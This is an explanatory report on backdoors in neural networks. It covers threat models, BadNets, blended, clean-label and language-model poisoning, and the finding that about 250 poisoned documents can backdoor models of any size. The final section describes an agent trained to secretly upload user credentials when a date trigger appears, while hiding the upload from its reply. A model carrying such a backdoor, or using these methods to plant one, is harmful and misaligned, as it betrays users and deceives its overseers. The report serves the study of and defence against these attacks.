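# Backdoors in Neural Networks: Poisoned Training Data and Altered Weights Compared

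## What is a backdoor, and what does the standard threat model assume?

A backdoor in a neural network is a hidden behaviour, planted by an attacker, that appears only when the input contains a trigger. The trigger can be a pattern, a phrase or some other condition that the attacker chose in advance. On all other inputs the network behaves normally. The behaviour that the trigger causes is called the payload. For example, a backdoored image classifier might mislabel any picture with a certain sticker in it, and a backdoored language model might write insecure code or stop refusing harmful requests. Backdoors are also often called trojans.

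Attackers have two main ways to insert a backdoor. They can use data poisoning, adding or altering training examples to change what the trained model does, or they can directly change the numbers inside the model. Data poisoning is the more common method in the research literature, according to *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a multi-year programme on backdoors at IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community.

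### Weights and training

A neural network is a function with a very large number of adjustable numbers in it. Each layer multiplies the outputs of the layer before by a table of numbers, adds a second set of numbers, and passes the result through a simple non-linear function. As Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) write it in *BadNets*, layer i computes

a_i = φ(w_i · a_{i−1} + b_i)

where a stands for the outputs, w for the weights proper, b for the biases and φ for the non-linear function. People usually call all the adjustable numbers together the weights, or the parameters.

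Training sets the network's weights. The training data for a classifier is a collection of inputs, each with its correct label, and a loss function measures how far the network's outputs are from those labels. Gradient descent reduces the loss. For each batch of examples, it computes whether slightly increasing each weight would raise or lower the loss, then moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers it. The model is the resulting file of weights. This procedure does not distinguish patterns the developer wanted from patterns somebody slipped into the examples. If a small mark in the corner of an image reliably predicts a label, using the mark lowers the loss.

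Large language models are trained in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text over an enormous corpus, much of it from the public web. Post-training then turns the model into an assistant or agent through fine-tuning on example answers, training on preferences between answers, and reinforcement learning. Image models are also trained in stages, with one party training a general network and another fine-tuning it on a smaller dataset for a new task. Each stage uses its own data and produces a file of weights that the next stage starts from, so an attacker can tamper with the data or the weights at several points.

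### The two conditions

A backdoor has to work when the trigger is there and stay out of sight when it is not. Two numbers capture this, and Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, give the usual formulas. Write f for the model, (x, y) for a test input and its correct label, T(x) for the same input with the trigger added, and t for the label the attacker wants. Then

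clean accuracy = Pr[ f(x) = y ]

attack success rate (ASR) = Pr[ f(T(x)) = t ]

with both probabilities taken over the test set. A successful backdoor has a high ASR and a clean accuracy close to that of an honestly trained model. No fixed number marks "high" or "close". Gu and colleagues turn the condition on accuracy into a pass mark: the user picks a threshold and accepts the model only if it reaches that threshold on test data the user kept back.

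Suppose a test set has 1,000 photographs of road signs, 200 of them speed-limit signs. A network without a backdoor labels 950 correctly, for a clean accuracy of 95.0%. A suspect network labels 944 correctly, or 94.4%, a difference few buyers would worry about. To measure the attack success rate (ASR), a tester who knows the trigger, in this case a sticker, pastes it onto the 800 photographs that do not show speed-limit signs and counts how many the suspect network labels as speed-limit signs. If the count is 776, the ASR is 776/800 = 97%. The network without a backdoor makes the same mistake on 12 of those 800 photographs, or 1.5%, so the sticker alone does not explain the result.

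Leaving out the 200 real speed-limit signs keeps correct classifications from inflating the ASR. If the tester had stamped all 1,000 signs and the network without a backdoor had still recognised 190 of the 200, its "ASR" would have been 20.2% (those 190 plus the 12 other signs it misclassified as speed limits, out of 1,000). The formula in the survey by Abbasi and colleagues averages over the whole test set, so it allows this inflation. This is one reason to look for a control result from a network without a backdoor beside any reported ASR.

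The example also shows that a buyer can compute clean accuracy but not the ASR, because the buyer does not have the trigger.

For language models there is often no single correct label, so ASR is the share of triggered prompts on which the model produces the payload, and a general benchmark replaces clean accuracy. Reese and colleagues used MMLU, a multiple-choice test across many academic subjects. MMLU is a looser check than accuracy is for a sign classifier, because a model can keep its score while its behavior changes in ways the test doesn't measure.

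### BadNets

In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the attack taxonomy of the US standards institute NIST, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) credit a 2017 paper by Gu and colleagues at New York University with the first backdoor poisoning attack. They note that Chen and colleagues introduced a version with a blended trigger at the same time.

Training is expensive, so people rent it from a cloud service or download a network that someone else trained. A dishonest supplier could in principle add a second network that detects the trigger, and a final layer that lets the second network's output override the first's. But the user normally specifies the architecture and would notice a second network. Gu and colleagues therefore asked whether the ordinary network could both perform the task and detect the trigger if it had the right weights.

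They tried it on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, with a small network that classified 99.5% of them correctly. The trigger was a single bright pixel, or a small pattern of them, in the bottom right corner, where the original images are always dark. They added stamped copies of randomly chosen training images to the training set, gave the copies the label they wanted, and retrained the network. They built one backdoored network for each of the 90 ordered pairs of digits, so that one labelled a stamped 1 as a 5, for example. The error rate on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, and at least 99.91% of stamped images received the false label. In another version, the trigger raised every digit's label by one. That network mislabelled more than 99% of stamped images as intended, and its error on clean images was 0.48%, slightly below the 0.50% of the network without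 a backdoor. The attack still worked when stamped images made up 10% of the training set, though that is a large share compared with later attacks.

The best-known experiment used an object detector that finds road signs in photographs taken from a car and sorts them into stop signs, speed-limit signs and warning signs. The dataset had 8,612 images. The triggers were a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower, each about the size of a Post-it note. The dataset records where each sign is in its photograph, so the researchers could paste the trigger onto the sign at the right scale. They relabelled the stop signs with triggers as speed-limit signs and trained one network for each trigger.

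| Network | Clean accuracy, average | Clean accuracy, speed-limit signs | Stamped stop signs labelled speed limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 90.0% | 88.3% | not reported |
| Yellow square | 89.3% | 82.9% | 90.3% |
| Bomb | 87.1% | 76.3% | 94.2% |
| Flower | 90.2% | 84.7% | 93.7% |

A user who checked only the averages against a single pass mark would probably have accepted all three networks. But the bomb network lost 12 points on speed-limit signs, the target class, so a user who checked each class separately would have had reason to investigate.

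Gu and colleagues also stuck a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. This single photograph shows that a trigger pasted in by software can carry over to a physical object, but not how often it would do so at other distances or in worse light.

In another variant, the yellow square made the network assign any sign to a random wrong class, and accuracy on stamped images fell to 1.3%. The honestly trained network scored 82.0% on stamped images and 90.0% on clean ones, so covering part of a sign lowers accuracy even without a backdoor.

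The last experiment tested whether the backdoor survives when a user downloads the US network and retrains its final layers on clean photographs of Swedish signs. The retrained network reached 74.9% accuracy on clean images and 61.6% on images stamped with the trigger, compared with 72.7% and 70.2% for a Swedish network retrained from one without a backdoor. Although the paper made data poisoning famous as a way to plant backdoors, this experiment also included a small alteration of weights by hand. To widen the gap on stamped images, the researchers found the neurons in the US network that fired only when the trigger was present and multiplied the weights leading into them. With a factor of 20, accuracy on Swedish signs fell to 45.1% for stamped images and 68.3% for clean ones. The 25% drop reported in the paper's abstract comes from this edited version; without the edit, the gap is under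 nine points.

### What the attacker can do, knows and wants

A threat model is a set of assumptions about the attacker's abilities, knowledge and goals, and about the defender's resources. In *BadNets*, the attacker is the trainer and the defender is the user. The trainer can add examples with false labels, change settings such as the learning rate, or set the weights by hand, but cannot change the architecture or see the user's private test data. The trainer wants the network to pass the user's accuracy test, but to give either a chosen answer or any wrong answer on inputs that contain the trigger.

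Later work keeps the attacker's goal but assumes fewer powers. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) assumes an attacker who can alter a fixed number of examples in a language model's pretraining or fine-tuning data. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) assumes write access to a finished model file, which a malicious maintainer or someone with a stolen publishing account would have. This attacker has a small reference corpus but cannot access the victim's private training data or prompts, or observe the model in use. In *Can LLMs Write Backdoors?* (2026), a general-purpose language model edits the weights. It receives the target's weights and an instruction but no task examples, and it can neither run the target nor compute its gradients. As in 2017, the attack succeeds if the target outputs the attacker's chosen class when the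 trigger is present and classifies inputs normally otherwise.

An attacker or defender with white-box access can read the model's weights, while one with black-box access can only send it queries. Someone who plants documents on the web for a future model to train on may never see that model's weights, whereas an attacker who edits a model file can read all of them.

The trigger also has to reach the input. Vassilev and colleagues describe backdoor attacks as the only ones in the literature that need control of both training data and test data. In the sign example, the attacker poisons the photographs and later sticks the note on the sign. Neither requirement always holds. An attacker who has the weights does not need the victim's training data. Reese and colleagues describe triggers that occur naturally, such as a red car somewhere in the picture. The attacker mislabels training images that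 already have the feature and never has to alter an input afterwards, but can no longer decide when the backdoor fires.

Three related attacks are easy to confuse with backdoors. Some poisoning only lowers a model's accuracy on inputs in general, so ordinary testing tends to expose it. An adversarial example is an input optimised to fool a trained model, and it exploits a weakness that nobody had to plant. Prompt injection hides instructions in the text that a language model reads while in use, and does not change the weights.

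A backdoor can be hard to tell apart from other weaknesses in a network. Reese and colleagues report that their programme had problems with false alarms throughout, because a network that consistently gets one class wrong, or has a strong adversarial weakness, can look much like one with a backdoor. The confusion persisted even though their test team tried to train models that were both accurate and resistant to adversarial examples. A weakness is a backdoor partly because somebody put it there, and the network's behaviour alone may not show whether anyone did.

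### Sorting attacks by what the attacker can write to

For a victim, it is more useful to classify backdoor attacks by what the attacker was able to write to than by whether the algorithm poisons examples or edits weights. Reese and colleagues considered an attacker who downloads a public model, fine-tunes it to add a backdoor and uploads the result under a similar name. The attacker may well use poisoned examples for the fine-tuning, but those examples never enter anyone else's dataset, so a victim who searched all their own training files would find nothing.

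An attacker who can write only to the **data** contributes examples that somebody else trains on. One who controls the **training procedure** can also change the settings and the code; Vassilev and colleagues mention tampering with the random number generator or a third-party library. An attacker who can write to the **weights** produces a weight-level implant, whether by fine-tuning, a calculated edit or multiplying weights by 20. The trainer in *BadNets* has all three kinds of access, though the attacks relied mostly on poisoned data, and some of the digit networks also required adjusting the training settings.

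A change to the **architecture** hides the behaviour in the network's structure, for instance in a doctored activation function. Reese and colleagues excluded such attacks from their programme, reasoning that a buyer can compare the structure with published designs and demand an explanation for any difference. A buyer cannot check the values of the weights by eye in this way.

**Hardware** is the least familiar place for a backdoor. In *HAMLOCK*, Amgain, Lobo and colleagues (2025) split a backdoor between a model and the specialised chip that runs it. They altered the weights around at most three neurons so that the trigger produced unusually high values there. One malicious circuit monitors a few bits of those values, and another then forces the wrong output. The combination reached an ASR of 100% on three image benchmarks. The model file by itself still classified triggered images correctly,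 so testing only the file would have shown an ASR near zero. They also claim that the circuits would escape hardware inspection, but they based this on the circuits' tiny size and did not run the hardware tests.

In this report, an attack on weights means tampering with them, not stealing them. Copying a model file, or reconstructing a model from its answers to queries, breaches the model's confidentiality but does not change its behaviour.

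### Two defenders

The tools a defender can use depend on what the defender has access to. A developer who trains a model has the training data and can search it, remove suspicious examples and train again. A company that downloads a finished model has the weights, perhaps some clean test inputs, and no reliable record of how the model was made. If it rents the model through an online interface, it does not have the weights either. Reese and colleagues designed their programme for recipients of finished models, because so many organisations get models from vendors and public repositories. The programme largely excluded searching datasets for poison.

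Holding the training data must mean holding the examples used in gradient descent. The user in *BadNets* may own a clean dataset and send it out for training, while the stamped copies exist only on the trainer's machine. That user is no better able to find the backdoor than someone who downloaded the model. A developer with a web-scale corpus has every poisoned document, but Reese and colleagues consider it all but certain that nobody can validate that much data. If someone inserts a backdoor by altering the weights after training, the training data contains no sign of it. The developer can still compare the weights with an earlier copy or retrain from scratch, but a company that only downloaded the model can do neither.

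## How does poisoned training data plant a trigger?

An attacker who poisons training data does not need access to the model, because the victim creates the backdoor by training on that data. A classifier with two features is enough to show how gradient descent produces the backdoor.

### A classifier with two features

Suppose a model sorts road signs into stop signs and speed-limit signs, and reduces each photograph to two numbers. The evidence x is +1 if the sign looks like a stop sign and −1 if it looks like a speed-limit sign. The trigger t is 1 if there is a sticker on the sign and 0 if there isn't. The model computes a score

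z = a·x + b·t

and converts it into the probability that the sign is a stop sign, p = 1/(1 + exp(−z)). This is logistic regression. Say that 88% of the clean photographs that look like stop signs have the label "stop", and likewise for speed-limit signs, with the rest blurred or mislabelled. Training on clean data then settles at a = 2, because a score of +2 gives p = 0.88. The trigger weight b starts at 0.

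With the usual loss, the gradient on b is (p − y)·t, where y is 1 if the label is "stop" and 0 if it is "speed limit". On a clean photograph t is 0, so the gradient on b is zero however wrong the prediction is, and only poisoned examples can change b.

The attacker now adds a stop sign with a sticker and labels it "speed limit". The model gives it a score of +2, so the gradient on b is 0.88 − 0 = 0.88, close to the maximum of 1. Gradient descent lowers b. If each visit to the poisoned example moves b by half the gradient, training goes like this:

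| Visit | Score of the stop sign with sticker | Gradient on b | b afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 0.88 | −0.44 |
| 2 | 1.56 | 0.83 | −0.85 |
| 3 | 1.15 | 0.76 | −1.23 |
| 4 | 0.77 | 0.68 | −1.57 |
| 5 | 0.43 | 0.60 | −1.88 |
| 6 | 0.12 | 0.53 | −2.14 |

After six visits, the sticker outweighs the evidence for a stop sign, so the model classifies a stop sign with a sticker as a speed-limit sign. After 22 visits, the score is about −2, so the model is as confident in the false answer as it was in the true one.

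The table holds a fixed, but the poisoned example also lowers a, because the sign's ordinary appearance contributed to the answer that the poisoned label marks as wrong. The clean examples limit this drop. With one poisoned photograph for every 100 clean ones, and b stuck at zero, a would settle at 1.92 instead of 2, and the probability for a clean stop sign would fall from 88.1% to 87.2%. No clean sign would change class. Most of this shift disappears when training changes b too. Once the score with the sticker reaches −2, the poisoned example has little error left to correct, and a settles at about 1.99. The trigger weight, b, has no effect on a clean photograph, because the model multiplies it by zero.

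Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues measured the same pattern in real image classifiers in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023). They put a small red square on 1% of the images in CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes, and gave them all the same label. They then trained 100,000 networks, each on a random half of the data, so the number of poisoned images varied by chance. The more poisoned images a network had trained on, the more strongly it favoured the attacker's label when the square was present, but its outputs on clean images did not change with that number.

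In dirty-label poisoning, the attacker gives the poisoned examples false labels, which make the attack easier to detect. In *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019) trained a classifier on 1,024 trusted images and used it to find the worst-fitting labels in a training set of 50,000 images, 100 of which were poisoned. The 300 images with the worst-fitting labels included about 20 of the poisoned ones, whose labels anyone could see were wrong.

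### Blended triggers

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, kept the false labels but made the trigger hard to see. They mixed a pattern k into the whole photograph x:

x′ = α·k + (1 − α)·x

where a small α makes the pattern faint. Their attacker knows neither the victim's model nor its training data. The victim was a face recognition network, trained on a dataset of around 600,000 images of 1,283 people. When 115 of the training images carried a faint pattern of random noise and a false name, the network's clean accuracy was 97.82%, compared with 97.83% without poison.

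The attacker can use a faint pattern in the training data, where someone might look, and a stronger one after training. This network's attack success rate was only 1.8% at a blend of 10%, but it rose to 53.7% at 20% and 97.4% at 50%. Strengthening the pattern corresponds to increasing t in the two-feature model, which lets the same weight b overcome more evidence.

The attack's success also depends on the pattern. With 57 poisoned images, a faint overlay of purple sunglasses gave an ASR above 90%, while a faint overlay of large black-framed glasses gave 7.25%. The black frames needed about ten times as many images to work as well. Chen and colleagues suggest that the sunglasses are easier to learn because they cover more of the face. Unlike the two-feature model, which starts with a sticker detector, a real network has to learn to detect the trigger during training.

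Chen and colleagues considered two simple inspections of the training data. Counting the images for each person does not help, because those counts already varied widely in the clean dataset. Discarding the 5% of images furthest from the average image removed none of the poisoned ones in the two attacks they tested. Blending does not hide the wrong labels, though, so a reviewer who compares faces with names could still notice them.

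### Poison with correct labels

In clean-label poisoning, the poisoned images carry the labels that an honest person would give them. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, did this with feature collision. Write f for the outputs of the network's second-to-last layer, which represent what the network has extracted from an image. The attacker takes a base image, such as a dog, and a target image, such as one particular fish, and searches for a poison image p that minimises

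‖f(p) − f(target)‖² + β·‖p − base‖²

The first term makes the poison's internal representation nearly the same as the fish's. The second keeps the poison looking like the dog, so a person labels it "dog". When the victim trains a model on the poison, the class boundary has to move to put the poison on the dog side, which puts the fish there too.

Shafahi and colleagues ran this attack 1,099 times, each time with a different target and a single poison image. Every run succeeded, and accuracy on other images fell by an average of 0.2 percentage points. The conditions favoured the attack. The victim retrained only the last layer of a downloaded network, and that layer had more weights (2,048) than there were training images (1,801), so it could fit every image, including the poison.

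A single poison image failed when all the layers of a smaller network were retrained. The early layers changed until the poison's representation was again close to those of ordinary images in its class, while the target's representation stayed about the same. The attack then needed about 50 poison images, each with a faint overlay of the target, and succeeded about 60% of the time on one pair of classes. *MetaPoison* (2020) later succeeded without the overlay and without relying on the poison and target having similar representations.

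This form of feature collision changes the network's answer for one chosen photograph, which the attacker leaves unaltered. It is not a backdoor in the sense used here because there is no trigger to put on other inputs. It also requires knowledge of the victim's network. *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (2019) describes it as reliable when the attacker has white-box access.

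Turner and colleagues combined correct labels with a trigger. The obvious method, putting the trigger on images that already belong to the target class, barely works, and the two-feature model shows why. Suppose the attacker wants the sticker to turn speed-limit signs into stop signs, and adds real stop signs with stickers, correctly labelled. The model already gives them p = 0.88, so the gradient on b is 0.88 − 1 = −0.12. That is about a seventh of the gradient from a false label, and it shrinks as b grows. To outweigh the evidence of a speed-limit sign, b has to pass 2, which takes 98 visits instead of six. In Turner and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10, poisoning a quarter of the target class this way raised the ASR above 50% for only one of the ten classes.

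They made the poisoned images hard to recognise without the trigger. They altered each image slightly so that a separately trained network tended to mistake it for another class, while a person still saw the correct one. In the two-feature model, this is like changing x from +1 to −1 on a photograph that people still recognise as a stop sign. The score becomes −2, p becomes 0.12, and the gradient on b is −0.88, which is as large as with a false label even though this label is correct.

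With 75 such images, the attack success rate passed 50% for half of the classes. With a much fainter trigger, the attack needed at least 300 images, or 0.6% of the training set. Clean accuracy did not noticeably change, except when the whole target class was poisoned. The network then relied completely on the trigger and misclassified images of that class that lacked it.

Turner and colleagues also tested this explanation directly. Throughout training, the loss on the poisoned images was similar to or lower than the loss on clean ones. When they removed the trigger from the same images, the loss stayed high, so the network was using the trigger to get them right. Adding a little random noise to the images helped the attack, but adding a lot ruined it, even though very noisy images are the hardest to recognise. If an image has no evidence left in it, the network can fit the label with a small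 weight on the trigger, and that weight never has to grow large enough to outweigh evidence for another class.

### Triggers that depend on the image

Each backdoor so far uses the same pattern in every poisoned image, so a defender can look for the repetition. In *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers*, Li, Li and colleagues (2020) avoided this repetition with an encoder, a network that hides a short string in a picture as faint noise. The noise differs from picture to picture even though the string stays the same, and the victim's network learns to associate the hidden string with the attacker's label. The attacker only has to supply the poisoned images, which made up 10% of the training set in their experiments.

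Li and colleagues point out that this undermines several defences that assume the poisoned images share a trigger. Some search for a single pattern that makes the network assign any image to one class, or for a region that affects predictions in the same way across many images. Another pastes other pictures over a suspicious image and checks whether the prediction stays the same. Checking the labels by eye is still useful, because Li and colleagues relabel their poisoned images, as in dirty-label poisoning.

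An attacker can also make each trigger work only on the image it was made for. In *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack* (2020), a generator network draws a pattern for each image, and some training examples pair an image with another image's pattern but keep the correct label. These examples penalise the classifier for reacting to every pattern, so it has to learn whether a pattern belongs to the image.

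The trigger in *WaNet* (Nguyen and Tran, 2021) bends the whole image slightly, as if it were seen through uneven glass, and adds nothing to it. The attacker controls the training process and does not rely on poisoned data alone, which gave a backdoor that worked but was easy to find because the network had learned tiny pixel-level traces of the editing instead of the bend. Nguyen and Tran therefore added images with other random distortions and correct labels, so that only one particular bend produced the payload. On CIFAR-10 the ASR was 99.55% and clean accuracy 94.15%, and the network still classified 93.55% of randomly distorted images correctly.

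Human inspectors recognised most of the warped images in Nguyen and Tran's own test, although Nguyen and Tran call the trigger imperceptible. The inspectors misjudged 38.6% of the backdoored images and 28% of the images overall, compared with less than 8% overall for earlier attacks.

### Language models

In pretraining, a language model has no separate labels for an attacker to falsify, because the next token (a word or part of a word) is the label. The gradient has the same form as before: for the score of the token that comes next, it is the model's probability for that token minus one. If an attacker's document puts an unlikely continuation after the trigger, and the model gives the next token a probability of 0.001, the gradient is −0.999, which pushes that token's score up. A language model uses the same weights for all text, so the separation between triggered and clean text is less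 exact than in the two-feature model, but it is almost as exact when the trigger is a phrase that hardly occurs elsewhere. In the pretraining experiments of *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), the poisoned documents contained ordinary text, then the trigger, then random tokens, and the models learned to produce gibberish after the trigger.

Post-training gives an attacker fewer examples to hide among but more control over how the model responds to a request. *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (Wan, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) studied collections of example tasks and answers that outsiders can contribute to. The poisoned examples paired a chosen phrase with a particular kind of answer on a few tasks. With as few as 100 of these examples in the training data, the model gave consistently negative judgements or useless answers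 when the phrase appeared, including on many tasks the attacker had not poisoned. The association it had learned was not tied to one task. Larger models were more vulnerable in these experiments.

In preference training, people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and reinforcement learning trains the language model to get high scores from the reward model. *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) assumes a malicious annotator who adds a trigger to harmful requests and marks the more harmful answer as better. Poisoning 0.5% of the comparisons cut the reward model's accuracy on triggered requests from 75% to 44%, but the attacker had to poison around 5% for the backdoor to reach the language model, in models of up to 13 billion parameters. The language model doesn't train on the poisoned comparisons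 directly, so it learns the backdoor only if it produces harmful answers to triggered requests during reinforcement learning and receives high scores for them.

In models that read and write computer code, the trigger can be a coding style. *Semantically-Equivalent Transformations-Based Backdoor Attacks against Neural Code Models* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that rewrites common constructions in a rare form that does exactly the same thing, such as an unusual choice of loop. Earlier attacks inserted odd variable names or lines that never run, which standard clean-up tools can remove. Across five tasks and six programming languages, the stylistic triggers often reached an attack success rate above 93% when 5% of the training examples were poisoned, and performance on the main task fell by less than 1%. Automated defences had detection rates that were on average more than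 25% lower for stylistic triggers than for inserted ones. Having a language model rewrite the code in a standard style disrupted about 63% of the stylistic triggers, compared with over 97% of the inserted ones.

Ye and colleagues choose triggers by how rare the style is in public code and how fast the loss on triggered examples falls early in training. Both measures predicted how well an attack would work, as the two-feature model would suggest. Rarity matters because honest examples that contain the trigger push the trigger's weight in the opposite direction from poisoned ones. If the training set had as many honest stop signs with stickers as poisoned ones, the two-feature model's best fit for a stop sign with a sticker would be p = 0.44, which only narrowly favors the attacker.

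### A backdoor as a strong feature

In the two-feature model, b, like a, is the weight on a feature that predicts the label in the training data. Khaddaj and colleagues developed this observation into an argument about what anyone can detect.

They define a feature as any function φ that returns 1 or 0 for an image, such as "contains cat ears". "Contains the trigger" is a feature by the same definition. Let g_φ(k) be the average output, on images with the feature, of networks whose training set contained exactly k examples with it. A higher output means that the network favours the label those images carry. The strength of the feature is the effect of one more example:

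s_φ(k) = g_φ(k + 1) − g_φ(k)

A backdoor works only if the output is low without the poisoned examples and high with all of them, so its strength, meaning how much one more example changes the output, must be large somewhere in between. But natural features can be strong too. One more photograph of a rare dog breed can noticeably improve a network's accuracy on that breed, while one more photograph with grass in it changes little.

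Two examples show how closely a planted trigger can resemble an ordinary feature of the data. Khaddaj and colleagues pasted hats onto photographs of cats in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, without changing the labels. Adding a hat to other images then pushed the network's predictions towards "cat". A reviewer would have seen correctly labelled photographs of cats in hats. They also found that adding a tennis ball to an image was enough to make a network trained on the unaltered dataset answer "tennis ball".

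They conclude that detecting backdoors in data is ill-defined unless the defender assumes something about the clean data or the attack. Existing defences assume, for instance, that the trigger is small, or that a network represents poisoned and clean examples differently. An attacker who knows the assumption can try to violate it, as the hats do by being larger than a defence expects a trigger to be.

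Khaddaj and colleagues instead assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. They argue that if a natural feature were stronger, it would make a better trigger, and there would be no reason to single out the planted one. This is reasonable if the aim is to remove anything an attacker could exploit. It is less helpful to a developer who needs the natural features, because a filter for strong features could also remove images of a rare dog breed.

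The assumption can also fail when there is too much poison. In one of their eight test settings, with 5% of the images poisoned, networks trained on half of the data had already learned the trigger so well that further poisoned examples made no difference. The measured strength was close to zero and separated poisoned from clean images only slightly better than chance. The gradient in the two-feature model shrinks in the same way once the model has fitted the poison. Measuring strength on samples of 30% of the data instead of 50% solved the problem, but the researchers knew which images were poisoned and could see that the first measurement had failed.

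The argument concerns what a defender can infer from the examples themselves. Records of where the data came from are separate evidence. If they showed that one account uploaded all the cats in hats on the same day, that would be suspicious even if the pictures looked natural. An association that nobody planted would leave no such record. Reese and colleagues call shortcuts that models learn from honest data, such as associating cows with grassy backgrounds, "natural Trojans", and warn that attackers can exploit these as well. They also found that some methods developed to detect planted backdoors can help find and fix such flaws.

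## How many poisoned examples does an attacker need?

In the two-feature model, six visits to one poisoned photograph reversed a prediction, and the calculation did not depend on the number of clean photographs. But researchers used to describe the amount of poisoned data as a share of the training set. Gu and colleagues reported that their digit attack worked with 10% of the training data poisoned, and Zhang and colleagues (2024) assumed that an attacker controls 0.1% of a language model's pretraining data.

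If an attacker had to poison a fixed share of the training data, larger models would be harder to poison because developers train them on more text. By a common rule of thumb, developers train a language model on about 20 tokens per parameter, so a model with 600 million parameters (600M) needs 12 billion tokens and one with 13 billion (13B) needs 260 billion. If the attacker had to supply 0.1% of those tokens in documents of 1,680 tokens each, they would need about 7,000 documents for the smaller model and about 155,000 for the larger one.

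### 250 documents in 260 billion tokens

In October 2025, Souly, Rando and colleagues tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained models with 600M, 2B, 7B and 13B parameters from scratch, following the 20-token rule, and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training data. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the usual amount of text. They trained each of the eight combinations of model and dataset size with all three poison counts and three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

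The payload was gibberish, which researchers can measure without fine-tuning the model first. They used perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is:

perplexity = exp( −(1/n) · Σ log p_i )

where p_i is the probability that the model gave to the i-th of n generated tokens. If every token had a probability of 1/20, the perplexity would be 20. Souly and colleagues had each model continue 300 clean excerpts, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the results. They counted an increase of more than 50 as a successful attack, because the text was then noticeably degraded. This is not an ASR: it measures how random the output becomes on average, and leaves open how many of the 300 prompts set off the payload.

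With 100 documents, no model learned the backdoor. With 250, models of every size learned it, and the increase in perplexity exceeded 200 by the end of training. For the 13B model, the poison fraction was

250 × 1,680 = 420,000 poisoned tokens

420,000 / 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.0000016, or 0.00016%

which is about 600 times less than the 0.1% that Zhang and colleagues had assumed. For the 600M model, the same documents made up 0.0035% of the tokens.

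Anthropic, an AI company that took part in the study, published curves showing when each model learned the backdoor. In the runs with 250 poisoned documents, perplexity began to rise after about 110 to 150 documents in the three larger models and after about 190 in the 600M model, which also ended with the weakest backdoor. The count therefore varied somewhat, but it did not grow with model size. In the runs with 500 documents, where the poison was twice as dense, perplexity began to rise after the models had seen roughly 100 to 125 documents, a point they reached much earlier in training.

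In the two-feature model, clean photographs never change the sticker's weight, which may explain why the clean data mattered so little. In a language model, clean documents could still gradually weaken the association. Souly and colleagues point out that larger models also learn from fewer examples, which may offset the dilution.

### Other payloads and later stages of training

Gibberish might be unusually easy to teach, so Souly and colleagues also tried a backdoor that makes a model switch from English to German. To avoid the expense of training from scratch again, they resumed pretraining from a published checkpoint of the 6.9B Pythia model, saved halfway through its original pretraining. They varied the poison fraction from 0.1% to 5%. Runs that had seen the same number of poisoned examples had about the same ASR, even though those with a lower poison fraction had seen far more clean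 text by then.

The model needed more poisoned examples when they were packed densely, making up as much as half of a batch. Souly and colleagues suggest that a model has to take a certain number of gradient steps on poisoned data, and that dense packing gives fewer of these steps for the same number of poisoned examples. They also took the Pythia model after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 batches of clean pretraining and trained it on only poisoned batches. Four batches were enough each time, so the amount of earlier clean data again made no difference. But each batch held 1,024 examples, so the model had seen about 4,100 poisoned ones, many times more than 250. The learning rate was also at its lowest in that test, which slows learning.

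The fine-tuning experiments gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, a backdoor that makes it comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the attack success rate, which depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. One model fine-tuned on 1,000 examples, 100 of them poisoned, complied with 96% of harmful requests that contained the trigger. However, the extra clean data consisted of ordinary instructions. Every dataset paired harmful requests with refusals as often as it paired triggered harmful requests with compliant answers, so the examples that most directly opposed the backdoor never outnumbered the poisoned ones.

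Souly and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo, through OpenAI's public interface, to switch to German. The ASR passed 80% with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. Ninety examples are 9% of the smallest dataset and 0.09% of the largest. Writing m for the poison count and n for the size of the dataset, they fitted the formula

ASR = (2/n)^(0.9^m)

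Solving it for m shows that the number of poisoned examples needed for a given ASR grows with the logarithm of the logarithm of n. Raising n from 1,000 to 100,000 examples increases the number needed for an ASR of 80% by about 17%. Souly and colleagues warn that many other formulas would behave similarly over the range they tested, so this one describes their results but is a poor guide to much larger datasets.

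The learning rate made a larger difference. On a dataset of 1,000 examples, reaching an ASR of 80% took 20 poisoned examples at the original learning rate and 90 at a sixteenth of that rate. Likewise, in the two-feature model, if each visit moves the sticker's weight half as far, reversing the prediction takes 12 visits instead of six. An attacker who only contributes data cannot choose the learning rate, so they cannot calculate exactly how many poisoned examples they need.

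### A higher threshold for a tool-calling agent

In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) measured how many poisoned examples an attacker needs for a more complicated payload. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, as an agent that carries out software tasks by issuing commands. The trigger is the date in the system message, the background text the agent receives before the user's request. Once the date reaches a chosen year, the agent issues the correct command along with one that uploads the user's credentials, and does not mention the upload in its reply.

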